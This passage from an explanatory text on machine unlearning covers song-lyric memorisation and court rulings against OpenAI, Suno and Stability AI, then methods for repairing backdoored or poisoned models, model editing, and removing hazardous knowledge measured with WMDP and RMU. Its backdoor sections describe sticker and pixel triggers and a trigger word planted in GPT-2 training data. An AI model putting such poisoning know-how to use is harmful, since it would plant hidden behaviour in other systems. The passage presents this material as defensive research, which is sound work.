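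These figures understate how widely the lyric appears, since a change in punctuation or capitalization can prevent a match and a translation never matches. They also don't show which documents the model learned the lyric from. Jha and colleagues cite work by Liu and others in which models completed texts verbatim even after researchers had removed every exact match from the training data.

### When a lyric counts as extractable

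To measure whether a model can reproduce a work, Jha and colleagues slide a window along the text. They give the model 100 characters, x, and calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the next 100, z. A model generates text one token at a time, so this is a product with one factor per token:

p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) · p(z₂ | x, z₁) · … · p(zₙ | x, z₁, …, zₙ₋₁)

A passage counts as extractable if the product is at least 0.001, which means that the model would produce it at least once in a thousand attempts on average. A hundred characters of English come to roughly 25 tokens, and small differences per token add up over that length:

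| Probability of each correct token | Probability of all 25 | Attempts needed on average | Extractable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8²⁵ ≈ 0.004 | about 265 | Yes |
| 0.76 | 0.76²⁵ ≈ 0.001 | about 950 | Just |
| 0.7 | 0.7²⁵ ≈ 0.0001 | about 7,500 | No |

A method can therefore make an extractable passage non-extractable by making the model only slightly less sure of each word. If a million people tried to extract the passage in the last row, about 130 would still get it word for word. The measure also assumes that the user has the preceding 100 characters, but someone who just asks for the lyrics doesn't have them.

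Extractability does not prove that a model trained on a song. Two of the models gave high probabilities to parts of "Drive", another song by The Weeknd, even though it came out after their training. The chorus is so repetitive that a model can continue it from the prompt alone.

### Fifty works to forget

For each of six models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Jha and colleagues picked 50 works to suppress from those with at least 5% of their passages extractable. (One model had only 38 such works.) They built forget sets in two ways. The practical way was to search the training text, by keyword or for exact matching strings, and use the results. The other, which they call "evaluation-aware", was to use all the passages on which they would later test the model.

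They used SimNPO, one of the methods from the test with invented authors. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Source of the forget set | Fall in extractable passages, requested works | Fall in extractable passages, all other works | Change on questions about the works (points) | Change on general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, early training text | 21.4% | 23.4% | −1.1 | −0.5 |
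| Keyword search, later training text | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Exact matches, later training text | 21.6% | 26.2% | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| The test passages themselves | 99.4% | 86.3% | −6.5 | −5.5 |

With the forget sets from searches, the models could still recite most of what they were meant to forget, and they lost slightly more of the works that no one had asked to withdraw. With the test passages, the models forgot nearly all of the requested works, but also most of the others. Some models lost more ability than the average. Llama 3.1 lost 37.6 points on a set of reasoning tasks, and Qwen3's accuracy on questions about the works fell from about 35% to 13%.

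The searches' weak results are partly due to SimNPO. On the three models where Jha and colleagues compared methods, SimNPO with the keyword-search forget sets reduced extractable passages from the requested works by 10.5%. UNDIAL, with the same sets, reduced them by 98.2%, but it also reduced extractable passages from the other works by 83.5%. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a version of itself that gives the correct next word a lower score. When the forget set was the test passages themselves, UNDIAL removed all extractable passages from the requested works without lowering the average score on general tests, but it still removed 84.1% of those from the other works. No combination of method and forget set strongly suppressed only the requested works.

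This loss may be less serious than it looks, because most of the other songs are also in copyright and a company might be glad if its model stopped reciting them. It would mind more if it had paid for a licence to some of them, or if its model could no longer quote a public-domain novel. The training setup may also have contributed to the loss, since the retain set consisted of Wikipedia passages and didn't train the models to keep other lyrics. A retain set with songs in it might give a better result. The experiment suggests that the methods taught the models to recite less in general, when a songwriter had asked for only one song to be removed.

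### Munich and London disagree

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely upheld GEMA's claims. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, the two sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. Its models could reproduce them almost unchanged in response to simple questions, such as what a song's chorus was.

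The court therefore treated the model itself as a copy. It found that the lyrics are "reproducibly fixed in the models" (quoted in Taylor Wessing, 2025), and said it did not need to decide how memorisation works in detail. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the exception for text and data mining covered the copies made while preparing the training data, but not the memorised lyrics. The court also held OpenAI, not the users who typed the questions, responsible for the outputs.

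OpenAI has appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (April 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that models learn statistical relationships and store no copies that anyone could simply retrieve. Hamburg's data protection authority takes a similar position on personal data. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* also objects that the court stretched the word "reproduction" far beyond its purpose.

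OpenAI's argument is hard to accept for a lyric that the model reproduces when asked for it by title. It is stronger for the great majority of training texts, which nobody can extract from the model. The Munich court's reasoning gives their authors no claim against the model, because that reasoning applies only to memorised text.

The same court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores a song in a compressed and slightly degraded form. The court applied American fair-use law to the copying in the United States, and found infringement in the training as well as in the model and its outputs. Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by bypassing download restrictions. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against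 Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports a ban on outputs that closely imitate six songs, and Rath (2026), in *Gericht stärkt Urheberrecht gegen KI-Musikfirma*, adds that Suno must pay damages.

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London had reached the opposite view of models. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, whose image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on Getty's pictures. Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP* explains that the court held that an "infringing copy" must at some point have contained or stored a copy of the work, and that the model never had.

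The evidence may partly explain the difference. The Munich judges had nearly complete lyrics, whereas Getty had dropped its claim about outputs by the end of the trial. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* reports that Getty said it did so because Stability had agreed to block the relevant prompts. Getty also dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any training had taken place in Britain. The High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model is an infringing copy, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty was to ask the Court of Appeal in 2026 to find Stability liable.

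American courts have mostly not considered whether a model's parameters are copies of the works it was trained on. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by book authors, did not address the question. According to Taylor Wessing, memorisation mattered in that case only as a possible source of harm to the market for the books, and the plaintiffs had offered too little proof of harm.

### Whether anyone has had to unlearn

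The largest settlement, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, concerned pirated files. A federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books could be fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic had stored over seven million pirated books and settled for $1.5 billion, which Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, calls a new ceiling. The terms, announced in September 2025, came to about $3,000 a book and required Anthropic to destroy the files it had downloaded, but not to change its models.

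When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of all models and training sets that incorporate its articles. American copyright law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies, but there are no reports that the court has granted this request.

None of these rulings and settlements, as reported, required a company to unlearn a work. The Munich order against OpenAI comes closest, because it forbids the company from reproducing the lyrics or storing them on infrastructure in Germany. A filter would stop the model from outputting the lyrics but leave them in its parameters. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court recognised how hard it is to remove data from a trained model but still held the provider responsible for preventing further infringements. The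 firm suggests OpenAI might need filters together with licences or retraining.

If the order survives the appeal, OpenAI may be able to comply without fully removing the lyrics. The court treated people's ability to extract the lyrics as evidence that the model contained them. A change to the parameters that made extraction practically impossible might therefore be enough, even if the lyrics still had some influence on the model. The court would then have to decide how much effort extraction must take before it no longer counts. CleanSlate sets this limit at a thousand attempts.

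A settlement can also lead a developer to remove works without using an unlearning method. When Warner Music settled with Suno in November 2025, the companies announced that Suno would introduce licensed models in 2026 and retire its existing ones. If Suno trains the new models from scratch on licensed music alone, this will remove the unlicensed recordings just as retraining would.

### Promises to musicians

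Some in the music business fear that developers will use unlearning as a sales pitch. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, August 2026) describes companies that reassure musicians by saying they can always take the music out later. The article names no company that has said so. It relies mainly on Chris Castle of the website MusicTechPolicy, who has set up a Machine Unlearning Research Hub to collect research on the subject.

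Castle rightly warns musicians not to confuse a contractual promise to leave their works out of future training with proof that an existing model no longer retains them. Houghton goes too far when he advises musicians to tell platforms that later removal isn't feasible. A company can retrain a model without a song, but the obstacle is the cost. A musician with enough bargaining power could ask for a contract that sets a date by which the company must retire any model trained on her work.

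### Payment, filters and a store outside the model

Houghton recommends insisting on consent and payment before training, and Liu also prefers payment to unlearning, as in his story of Alice, Bob and the eaten cheesecake. The comparison has limits beyond those Liu concedes. Bob eats the cheesecake once, but a company can keep earning money from a model for years, so a single payment may be too little. A songwriter may also care more about control than money, for instance if she doesn't want a machine to write advertising jingles in her style. Liu mentions that people may see their data as labour that they have an interest in controlling.

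Setting the price is difficult too. Liu mentions Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a joint gain according to what each participant adds, averaged over every order in which they could join. Suppose two newspapers report the same event, and either report alone would make a model's answers worth 10 more, but having both adds nothing further. Removing either report alone would lose nothing, so a comparison with a model retrained without it would value each report at zero. The Shapley value gives each newspaper 5, because each comes first, and so adds the full 10, in half of the orders. With thousands of works, nobody can train a model for every combination, so any real price would be an estimate.

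For verbatim copying, a filter has a clear advantage over the methods in CleanSlate. A company that runs its own model can compare each answer with a database of lyrics and block long matches. The songwriter's chorus stops appearing, and the model keeps everything else it has learned. Liu observed in 2024 that companies seemed to be choosing such guardrails over unlearning. Filters work less well for pictures and loose imitations, where nobody can define a match, and they don't address a claim that the model itself is a copy. Some providers, such as OpenAI with its "Copyright Shield", also promise to cover customers' costs if a rights holder sues, but this does not protect the authors.

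The remaining option is not to train on the works at all. Liu describes a system that keeps works such as newspaper articles in a searchable store outside the model. When a user asks about the news, the system looks up the relevant articles and adds them to the prompt. If the newspaper withdraws its articles, the company deletes them from the store, and the system no longer uses them in its answers. Liu cites work by Min and colleagues in which this approach did almost as well as ordinary training on a measure of how well a model predicts text.

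The company would still have to keep the articles out of the training data, and the song with 147 documents shows how hard that is. Anyone who wants to copy an article may also find it easier to extract from the prompt than from the parameters. A model can't look up some of what it learns from good writing, such as how to be concise. The store is a collection of copies, so the company may need a licence for it, but the company can record which articles each answer used and pay the newspaper accordingly.

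## Repairing a model trained on bad data

Suppose a company trains a network on a million pictures to read road signs, and somebody has planted 10,000 doctored pictures among them. Each doctored picture shows a sign with a small yellow sticker and is labeled "speed limit 80", regardless of what the sign says. The trained network reads ordinary signs correctly, but anyone who puts a yellow sticker on a stop sign can make the network report a speed limit. This hidden behavior is called a backdoor, and the sticker is its trigger. The company later checks a random tenth of its data and finds 1,000 of the doctored pictures.

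Retraining the network without those 1,000 pictures may not remove the backdoor. The remaining 9,000 doctored pictures would still make up 0.9% of the training data, down from 1%, and the network would probably learn the backdoor again. Retraining on the same 999,000 pictures would give a contributor who had asked for the 1,000 back everything he wanted, so the retrained model is the standard of success for access revocation even though it can fail as a repair.

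### The definition of corrective unlearning

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, gave this problem its name. Corrective unlearning means undoing the harm done by bad training data when the developer may have found only part of those data. Their notation, with the numbers from the road signs, is:

- S_tr is the training data (a million pictures), and M_o is the model trained on them.
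- S_m is the manipulated part of S_tr (10,000 pictures).
- S_f is the part of S_m that the developer has found (1,000 pictures).
- α = |S_f| / |S_m| is the share found (here 0.1).
- D_m contains all the inputs on which the manipulation does harm. Every picture of a sign with a yellow sticker belongs to it, including pictures that nobody has taken yet.

A corrective method starts from M_o, S_tr and S_f and produces a repaired model, M_u. Goel and colleagues judge it by two accuracies, where x is a new input and y its true label:

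Acc_corr = Pr[M_u(x) = y, given that x is in D_m]

Acc_retain = Pr[M_u(x) = y, given that x is not in D_m]

To score well on the first, the model has to recognize a stop sign with a sticker as a stop sign; no longer reporting a speed limit isn't enough. The ideal is a model trained without any of S_m, like the model in the face example trained without any of the careless annotator's fifty errors. The company can't produce this model while it has identified only a tenth of the doctored pictures.

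Removing someone's correct but private data usually makes a model slightly worse, whereas removing bad data should improve it. The developer also has no privacy reason to discard the bad data, and can keep doctored pictures, for example, to study them and use them to look for others.

Goel and colleagues add that repair is then a statistical problem as well as a computational one, because the company has to draw conclusions about 9,000 pictures from the 1,000 it has. Results in learning theory suggest that doing so may be impossible if the known examples are few, the data have many dimensions and the manipulation is hard to detect.

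The definition also assumes that the found examples are a random sample of the bad ones. A random check of the data gives such a sample, but a tip-off may not. If the attacker had also used a blue sticker and the company had found only examples with the yellow one, it would have no examples of the blue one to learn from.

### When retraining brings the backdoor back

Goel and colleagues tested five methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of 50,000 small training photographs each, sorted into 10 and 100 classes. To create the backdoor, they turned about three pixels white in the bottom right corner of 500 pictures and gave all of these the same wrong label. To create "interclass confusion", they swapped the labels on half of the pictures in each of two similar classes. In CIFAR-10, this meant labeling 2,500 cats as dogs and 2,500 dogs as cats. In CIFAR-100, they did the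 same with maples and oaks.

They then ran each method with 10% of the bad pictures identified, then 20%, and so on up to all of them. Besides retraining and Selective Synaptic Dampening, they tested further training on the remaining data, Bad Teacher, and Scrub. Bad Teacher makes the model imitate an untrained network on the identified pictures, so that its answers there become random. Scrub alternates between moving the model away from its old answers on the identified pictures and preserving its answers on the rest.

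| Method | Backdoor | Swapped labels | Change in accuracy on unaffected pictures (CIFAR-10 backdoor, points) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the found pictures | No improvement with less than 80% found | Improves steadily as more are found | +0.8 | 49.9 |
| Further training on the rest | Poor, and worse than Scrub | Better than Scrub | +1.0 | 10.5 |
| Scrub | Poor with part of the data found | Worse than further training | +0.7 | 16.9 |
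| Bad Teacher | Poor | Poor | +0.3 | 33.2 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | Works with 10% found | No improvement | −8.9 | 1.8 |

When 80% of the backdoor pictures had been found, the other 100 were still in the training data. Goel and colleagues saw the same pattern in another run where they poisoned only 100 pictures, which helps explain why 100 leftover pictures can keep a backdoor working.

The swapped labels behave differently because they have less in common than the backdoor pictures do. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term regularity for how much the bad examples have in common. All the backdoor pictures share the same white pixels and the same label, so a network can learn the rule from a few of them and apply it to any picture with those pixels. Random labelling errors share nothing, so the network has to memorise each one separately,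 and an error that nobody has found does little harm beyond its own picture. Swapped cat and dog labels are in between.

The number of classes matters too. Goel and colleagues repeated the backdoor test on PCam, a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes with and without cancer. This time Scrub did well even when the developer had found few of the bad images. When there are only two classes, a model that moves away from the wrong answer arrives at the right one, but with ten it could end up at any of the other nine.

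### How Selective Synaptic Dampening works

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, designed their method mainly with deletion requests in mind. They reasoned that some parameters matter a great deal for the forget set and very little for everything else, and that shrinking only those would make the model forget. The method has four steps:

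1. It measures how important each parameter i is for the training data as a whole. For each example, it computes how fast the log-probability of the label changes as the parameter changes, squares the result, and averages over all examples. Call this F_D,i. (These averages are the diagonal of what statisticians call the Fisher information matrix.)
2. It computes the same average over the forget set alone, F_f,i.
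3. It takes the ratio r_i = F_f,i / F_D,i and leaves the parameter alone if r_i is no higher than a threshold τ.
4. Otherwise it multiplies the parameter by λ / r_i, or by 1 if that is smaller. The number λ controls how gently the method treats the parameters it has selected.

With τ and λ both set to 10, a parameter with a ratio of 5 doesn't change, one with a ratio of 20 shrinks to half its size, and one with a ratio of 800 shrinks to one eightieth of its size.

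The method never trains the model on the retain set, so any poisoned pictures left there can't reintroduce the backdoor. All the poisoned pictures rely on the same association between white pixels and a label, so the 50 that the developer has found can help identify the same parameters that the 450 it hasn't found would identify.

Goel and colleagues checked this explanation by looking at the ratios. For the backdoor, a few parameters stood out, with ratios as high as 800. For the swapped labels, no ratio reached 200, and the effect seemed to be spread over many parameters. Shrinking a few of them cannot undo such an effect, and shrinking many would damage the model's other knowledge.

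Even against the backdoor, accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 pictures fell substantially, from 90.5% to about 82%. The results also depend heavily on τ and λ, and Goel and colleagues reported the best of 50 combinations for each share of found data. They chose the best by averaging accuracy on ordinary pictures and the share of found pictures whose label changed, a score that a developer could also compute. But a changed label may still be wrong, so a model that only makes different mistakes could score well.

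*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Its version of the method changes more and more parameters until the model no longer gives the attacker's label to the poisoned examples that were found.

### With all the poison known

Retraining works if every bad example is found and removed, but methods that use less computation may still fail. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods using the complete list of poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computation used for the original training. None matched retraining against all the attacks.

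The attacks were harder to spot than three white pixels. One made tiny changes to training pictures and left their labels correct, but caused the model to misclassify one picture the attacker had chosen. Another planted a trigger word, such as "Disney", in film reviews so that a small language model (GPT-2) would misjudge any review containing it. A third aimed to make an image classifier less accurate overall.

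Results varied with the attack. Poisoning 1,250 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures to cause general damage reduced accuracy to 69.6%, and further training on the clean pictures raised it to 86.7%. The same training typically failed against the targeted attack on a chosen picture. Gradient ascent helped image classifiers against the targeted attack but reduced the generally damaged classifier to random guessing.

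Pawelczyk and colleagues also used a harmless poison to test removal. They added random noise to some training pictures and recorded it. A model that never trained on a noisy picture should not be especially sensitive to that noise, so its gradient for the picture should line up with the noise only by chance. After unlearning, the gradients still lined up with the recorded noise more than they should have, even though standard membership inference had suggested that most of the methods had removed the same pictures. This should also worry the man who withdrew his photographs, because an auditor who ran only standard membership inference could have wrongly concluded that they were gone.

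Unlearning methods may fail to remove the effects of poisoned data for two reasons. Poisoned examples seem to move a model's parameters much further than the same number of ordinary examples, so a method limited to a few steps runs out before it can move them back. The poison also seems to shift the parameters at right angles to the gradients of clean data, so training on clean data does not reverse the shift. The evidence comes from linear and logistic regression, where these distances and directions are easy to measure, and it may not carry over fully to deep networks.

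*MUBox* (2025) also assumes that the developer has found all the poison, and it too reports that success varies with the type and setting of the attack. One method kept its accuracy when unlearning 2,500 wrong labels but not 5,000.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Unlearning methods that train on the retain set degrade rapidly when a developer has found less than 80% of the bad data, but some newer methods avoid this problem. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as having it.

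REM, the method of Schoepf and colleagues, accepts that training on the remaining data will bring the bad association back, and tries to control where in the network it ends up:

1. It adds some new neurons to the trained network.
2. It makes the original part forget the found examples, using a gentler relative of gradient ascent and none of the retained data. This also damages the model's general accuracy.
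3. It repairs the damage by training the enlarged network on all the data, good and bad. Every example passes through all the old neurons but only some of the new ones, and the found bad examples all share the same new ones. Meanwhile, the method keeps pushing the bad examples out of the old part, so that the new neurons take up the bad association.
4. It deletes the new neurons.

Schoepf and colleagues corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random errors, swapped classes or a trigger. They averaged the results over these three faults and over cases where 10% to 100% of the corrupted pictures had been found. The network labeled 81% of the corrupted pictures correctly after REM, 54% after retraining without the found ones, and 49% after Potion. On clean test pictures, accuracy was about 90% after REM or retraining but only 53% after Potion. Potion was designed for triggers and works well against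 them, but with random errors it finds no small group of responsible parameters and damages the whole model. Such a method is a considerable risk for a developer that doesn't know what kind of fault it has.

If a developer no longer has the training data, *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for simulating the fault. For the road signs, the company would put yellow stickers on about a thousand new pictures and label them all "speed limit 80". It would then apply the task arithmetic described earlier, with these pictures as the unwanted material, and choose the smallest step after which the model reads no more than 1% of them as "speed limit 80".

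The score is accuracy on clean pictures multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. The method averaged 90.3 out of 100, close to the 94.5 of a model trained without the poison, while Potion averaged 54.5. These models had extensive earlier training, however. In tests with wrong labels, the method recovered much less of the lost accuracy in networks trained from scratch.

The company must also know what the trigger looks like. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) reconstructs the trigger and then unlearns it. Most of this research concerns small image classifiers, though *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests backdoor removal on text, including with the language model Qwen.

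### Correcting the label and keeping the picture

When only the label is wrong, deleting the whole example wastes a good picture. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, correct the faulty part and keep the rest. Their method builds on influence functions, a tool from statistics for estimating how much a result depends on one data point. Let Z be the faulty examples and Z′ the same examples after correction. The method looks for the parameters that would minimise

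L(θ; D) + Σ loss(z′, θ) − Σ loss(z, θ)

where L(θ; D) is the loss on the original training data and the sums run over Z′ and Z. The added terms cancel the faulty examples and put the corrected ones in their place. Instead of solving this from the beginning, the method estimates the change to the existing parameters directly. In the simplest version, it takes one gradient step that lowers the loss on the corrected examples and raises it on the faulty ones.

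Take the photograph of the 40-year-old man with the label "over 70". Gradient ascent on the wrong label would only make "over 70" less likely. The correction also makes his true age group more likely. For a classifier with the usual loss, the two terms for this picture combine to

ln p(over 70) − ln p(true age group)

so lowering the sum moves probability from the wrong group to the right one, and the method gets from the new label the information that Scrub lacked with ten classes.

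The same approach works for part of an input, which researchers call a feature. Warnecke and colleagues give the example of a credit card number in a collection of emails. A developer can replace the number with random digits and leave the rest of each message alone. In a language model, each word of the training text is both a label, which the model learns to predict, and an input, which it uses to predict the next word. The developer therefore has to correct the text in both roles.

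The method has a guarantee only for models with strongly convex losses, such as logistic regression. For deep networks, Warnecke and colleagues rely on experiments, in which the method was much faster than retraining or sharding and reached similar accuracy. The method also requires someone to know the right label, and it can't correct errors nobody has found.

### Facts that have gone out of date

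An outdated fact is a different kind of fault, because the training text may once have been right. Suppose Adler Optik, an invented company, had its head office in Munich for forty years and moved to Hamburg last spring. Thousands of web pages still place it in Munich. Deleting them would remove the company's history from the model without adding the move to Hamburg.

Researchers call the alternative model editing, which means changing one fact in a trained model and leaving the others alone. The best-known method is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It first looks for the place where the model recalls the fact:

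1. The program gives the model a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and records the activity in every layer.
2. It runs the sentence again with random noise added to the representation of "Space Needle", so that the model no longer finds the answer.
3. It restores the recorded activity at one place at a time and checks whether "Seattle" comes back.

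Restoring the middle layers at the last word of the subject's name had a particularly strong effect. Meng and colleagues therefore treat a matrix W in one of these layers as a kind of lookup table. It receives a vector k, the key, that represents the subject, and returns a vector v that carries what the model associates with it. To edit the fact, the program searches for a vector v* that makes the model give the new answer, and then changes the matrix:

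W_new = W + (v* − Wk*) · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here k* is the key for Adler Optik, and C summarises the keys that occur in a large sample of ordinary text. Multiplying W_new by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the edit changes the output by (v* − Wk*) multiplied by k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, which is close to zero if the two keys have little in common.

It is less clear that searching for the right place to edit helps. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that where a model seems to recall a fact was a poor guide to which layer was best to edit. An edit can evidently override the fact elsewhere in the model.

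A good edit has to change some related answers and leave others alone:

| Question | Answer after the move |
|---|---|
| Where is Adler Optik's head office? | Hamburg |
| Which large river flows through its home city? | The Elbe, no longer the Isar |
| Which optics companies have their head office in Hamburg? | The list now includes Adler Optik |
| Where was its head office ten years ago? | Still Munich |
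| Where is BMW's head office? | Still Munich |

Methods such as ROME do well on the first question and often on the last. Zhong, Wu and colleagues tested questions like the second in *MQuAKE* (2023), for example by editing a model to name a different British prime minister and then asking who the prime minister was married to. The edited models could usually repeat the new fact but failed badly when they had to combine it with another. The third question is hard because ROME changes what the model recalls about Adler Optik but not what it recalls about Hamburg.

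In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Biran and colleagues assembled 5,000 factual edits, along with the changes to related facts that should follow from them. Existing editing methods did not change related facts consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best results.

Even the success rates for the edited fact itself may have been too high. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier tests fed the model the correct words of the answer as it went along, so one mistake could not lead to another. When the models had to write their answers unaided, success fell from about 96% to 38.5%. The methods also broke down after 1,000 consecutive edits. AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) limits the accumulated damage by allowing only changes that leave the results for a sample of other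 facts unchanged, but this does not help the model work out what follows from an edited fact.

The old answer often remains in the model after an edit. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) recovered supposedly deleted facts from edited models in 38% of attempts. For Adler Optik, this is harmless or even useful, since the company used to be in Munich. It would matter if the old answer were a false statement about a real person, or if someone had asked for it to be erased.

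### Clean data, more training or a note in the prompt

Developers of small models hardly need these methods, because retraining is quick. It took Goel and colleagues about 50 minutes. Retraining is also the most reliable repair once the developer has found nearly all the bad data, so for a backdoor, a better search may help more than a better unlearning method. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) trains a second model to learn the backdoor as strongly as possible while unlearning ordinary examples, and then treats the examples that are easiest for this model as suspects. Some ordinary examples are just as easy, so the search flags some of them too, but discarding a few good pictures would usually do little harm.

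Further training on correct data takes less computation and works surprisingly well against wrong labels. Mozafari and colleagues gave 60% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures random wrong labels, which reduced accuracy to 51.9%. Further training on about 1,000 correctly labelled pictures raised it to 94.2%, compared with 91.8% for their own method. Further training also did better on Clothing1M, a large collection of clothing photographs with real labelling errors, reaching 71.6% against 69.3%.

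It failed against the backdoors, and the triggers kept working almost every time. Ordinary pictures of road signs have no stickers, so they never contradict the rule about stickers. A company could add correctly labeled pictures of signs with stickers, but it has to discover the trigger first.

For outdated facts, the easiest repair is to leave the model alone and supply the current fact at run time from a searchable store like the one Liu suggests for newspaper articles. When Adler Optik moves again, the company running the chatbot changes one entry. *MQuAKE*, by Zhong and colleagues, describes a similar system that keeps the edited facts outside the model, splits a question into steps, and checks each intermediate answer against the stored facts. This worked much better than changing the parameters, but it depends on finding the right entry. If a user asks which river flows past the head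 office of Germany's oldest lens maker, the system will answer with the Isar unless it works out that she means Adler Optik and looks up the company's entry.

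## Removing dangerous knowledge and harmful behaviour

The company with the road-sign network was looking for 10,000 doctored pictures, and with enough effort it could have found them all. A developer who doesn't want a language model to help anyone plan a biological attack has no similar set of bad documents to find, because the model may have learned the relevant information from ordinary textbooks and research papers. Toxic language raises the same difficulty. A developer can collect thousands of insults, but the problem is the model's general tendency to insult people, including in words that appear in none of those examples.

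The forget set is therefore only a sample of the target. The developer picks some texts on the unwanted subject and hopes the method will also remove everything else the model knows about it. Researchers have no retrained model to compare with, because nobody can say which documents the retraining should leave out, so they judge success by testing what the model can still do.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, rank unlearning tasks by how hard it is to trace the target back to training data. From easiest to hardest, the targets are single records, general knowledge spread over many documents, knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts, and abilities that arise when a model combines several skills. They therefore consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning. That judgement is about how precisely people can specify the target,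 and it remains difficult to prove that a model has forgotten even ten photographs.

### An exam in dangerous subjects

The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It cost over $200,000 to develop. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, about 1,270 of them on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

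A public test that asked for weapon recipes would be dangerous, so the questions cover preliminary steps, related topics and components. One asks which viral vector (a virus used to carry genes into cells) works in both dividing and non-dividing cells, something a gene therapy developer also needs to know.

Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish and kept them as a private test. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning with an early version of their method. This supports using the public questions as a stand-in for the private ones. A low score suggests that a model lacks facts an attacker would need, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

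### Scrambling the model's internal activity

Li and colleagues also introduced a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). When a language model reads a text, each layer turns every token into a long row of numbers, its activations, and passes them on to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce meaningless activations when the text is about the unwanted subject. It uses two losses:

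L_forget = average over tokens t in the forget set of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over tokens t in the retain set of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

M_new(t) denotes the activations at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and M_old(t) denotes those of a frozen copy of the original. The vector u is a random unit vector, drawn once and then held fixed. The number c sets the target vector's length, and α sets the weight given to retention.

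Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a token about a virus has the activations (1, 2), u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 20. The target is then (12, 16), and the token's forget loss starts at (1 − 12)² + (2 − 16)² = 317. As training lowers this loss, the later layers receive a vector about nine times as long as before, in a direction unrelated to viruses, which they can't process properly. For a token from the retain set, any change to the activations raises the loss.

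Li and colleagues kept the test questions out of training. Their forget set consisted of biology papers and passages from software documents, and their retain set came from Wikipedia. They had also collected retain texts on harmless biology and computing, but the method worked better without them, since texts so similar to the forget set could teach the model the unwanted knowledge again.

The first three score columns show the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would give 25%. MMLU is a general exam covering 57 subjects, and MT-Bench rates conversation out of ten.

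| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Two of the methods for repairing image classifiers did much worse on Zephyr. After Scrub, the model still answered 43.8% of the biology questions correctly, and its conversation score fell to 1.43. After Selective Synaptic Dampening, it still answered 50.2% of them correctly, and its general score fell to 40.7%.

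RMU caused a small average loss of general knowledge but a large loss in a few subjects. Zephyr kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science, but its scores fell sharply in virology and computer security, the general subjects closest to the forget set. Li and colleagues say the method removed introductory knowledge the model should have kept. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

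### Ignorance or confusion

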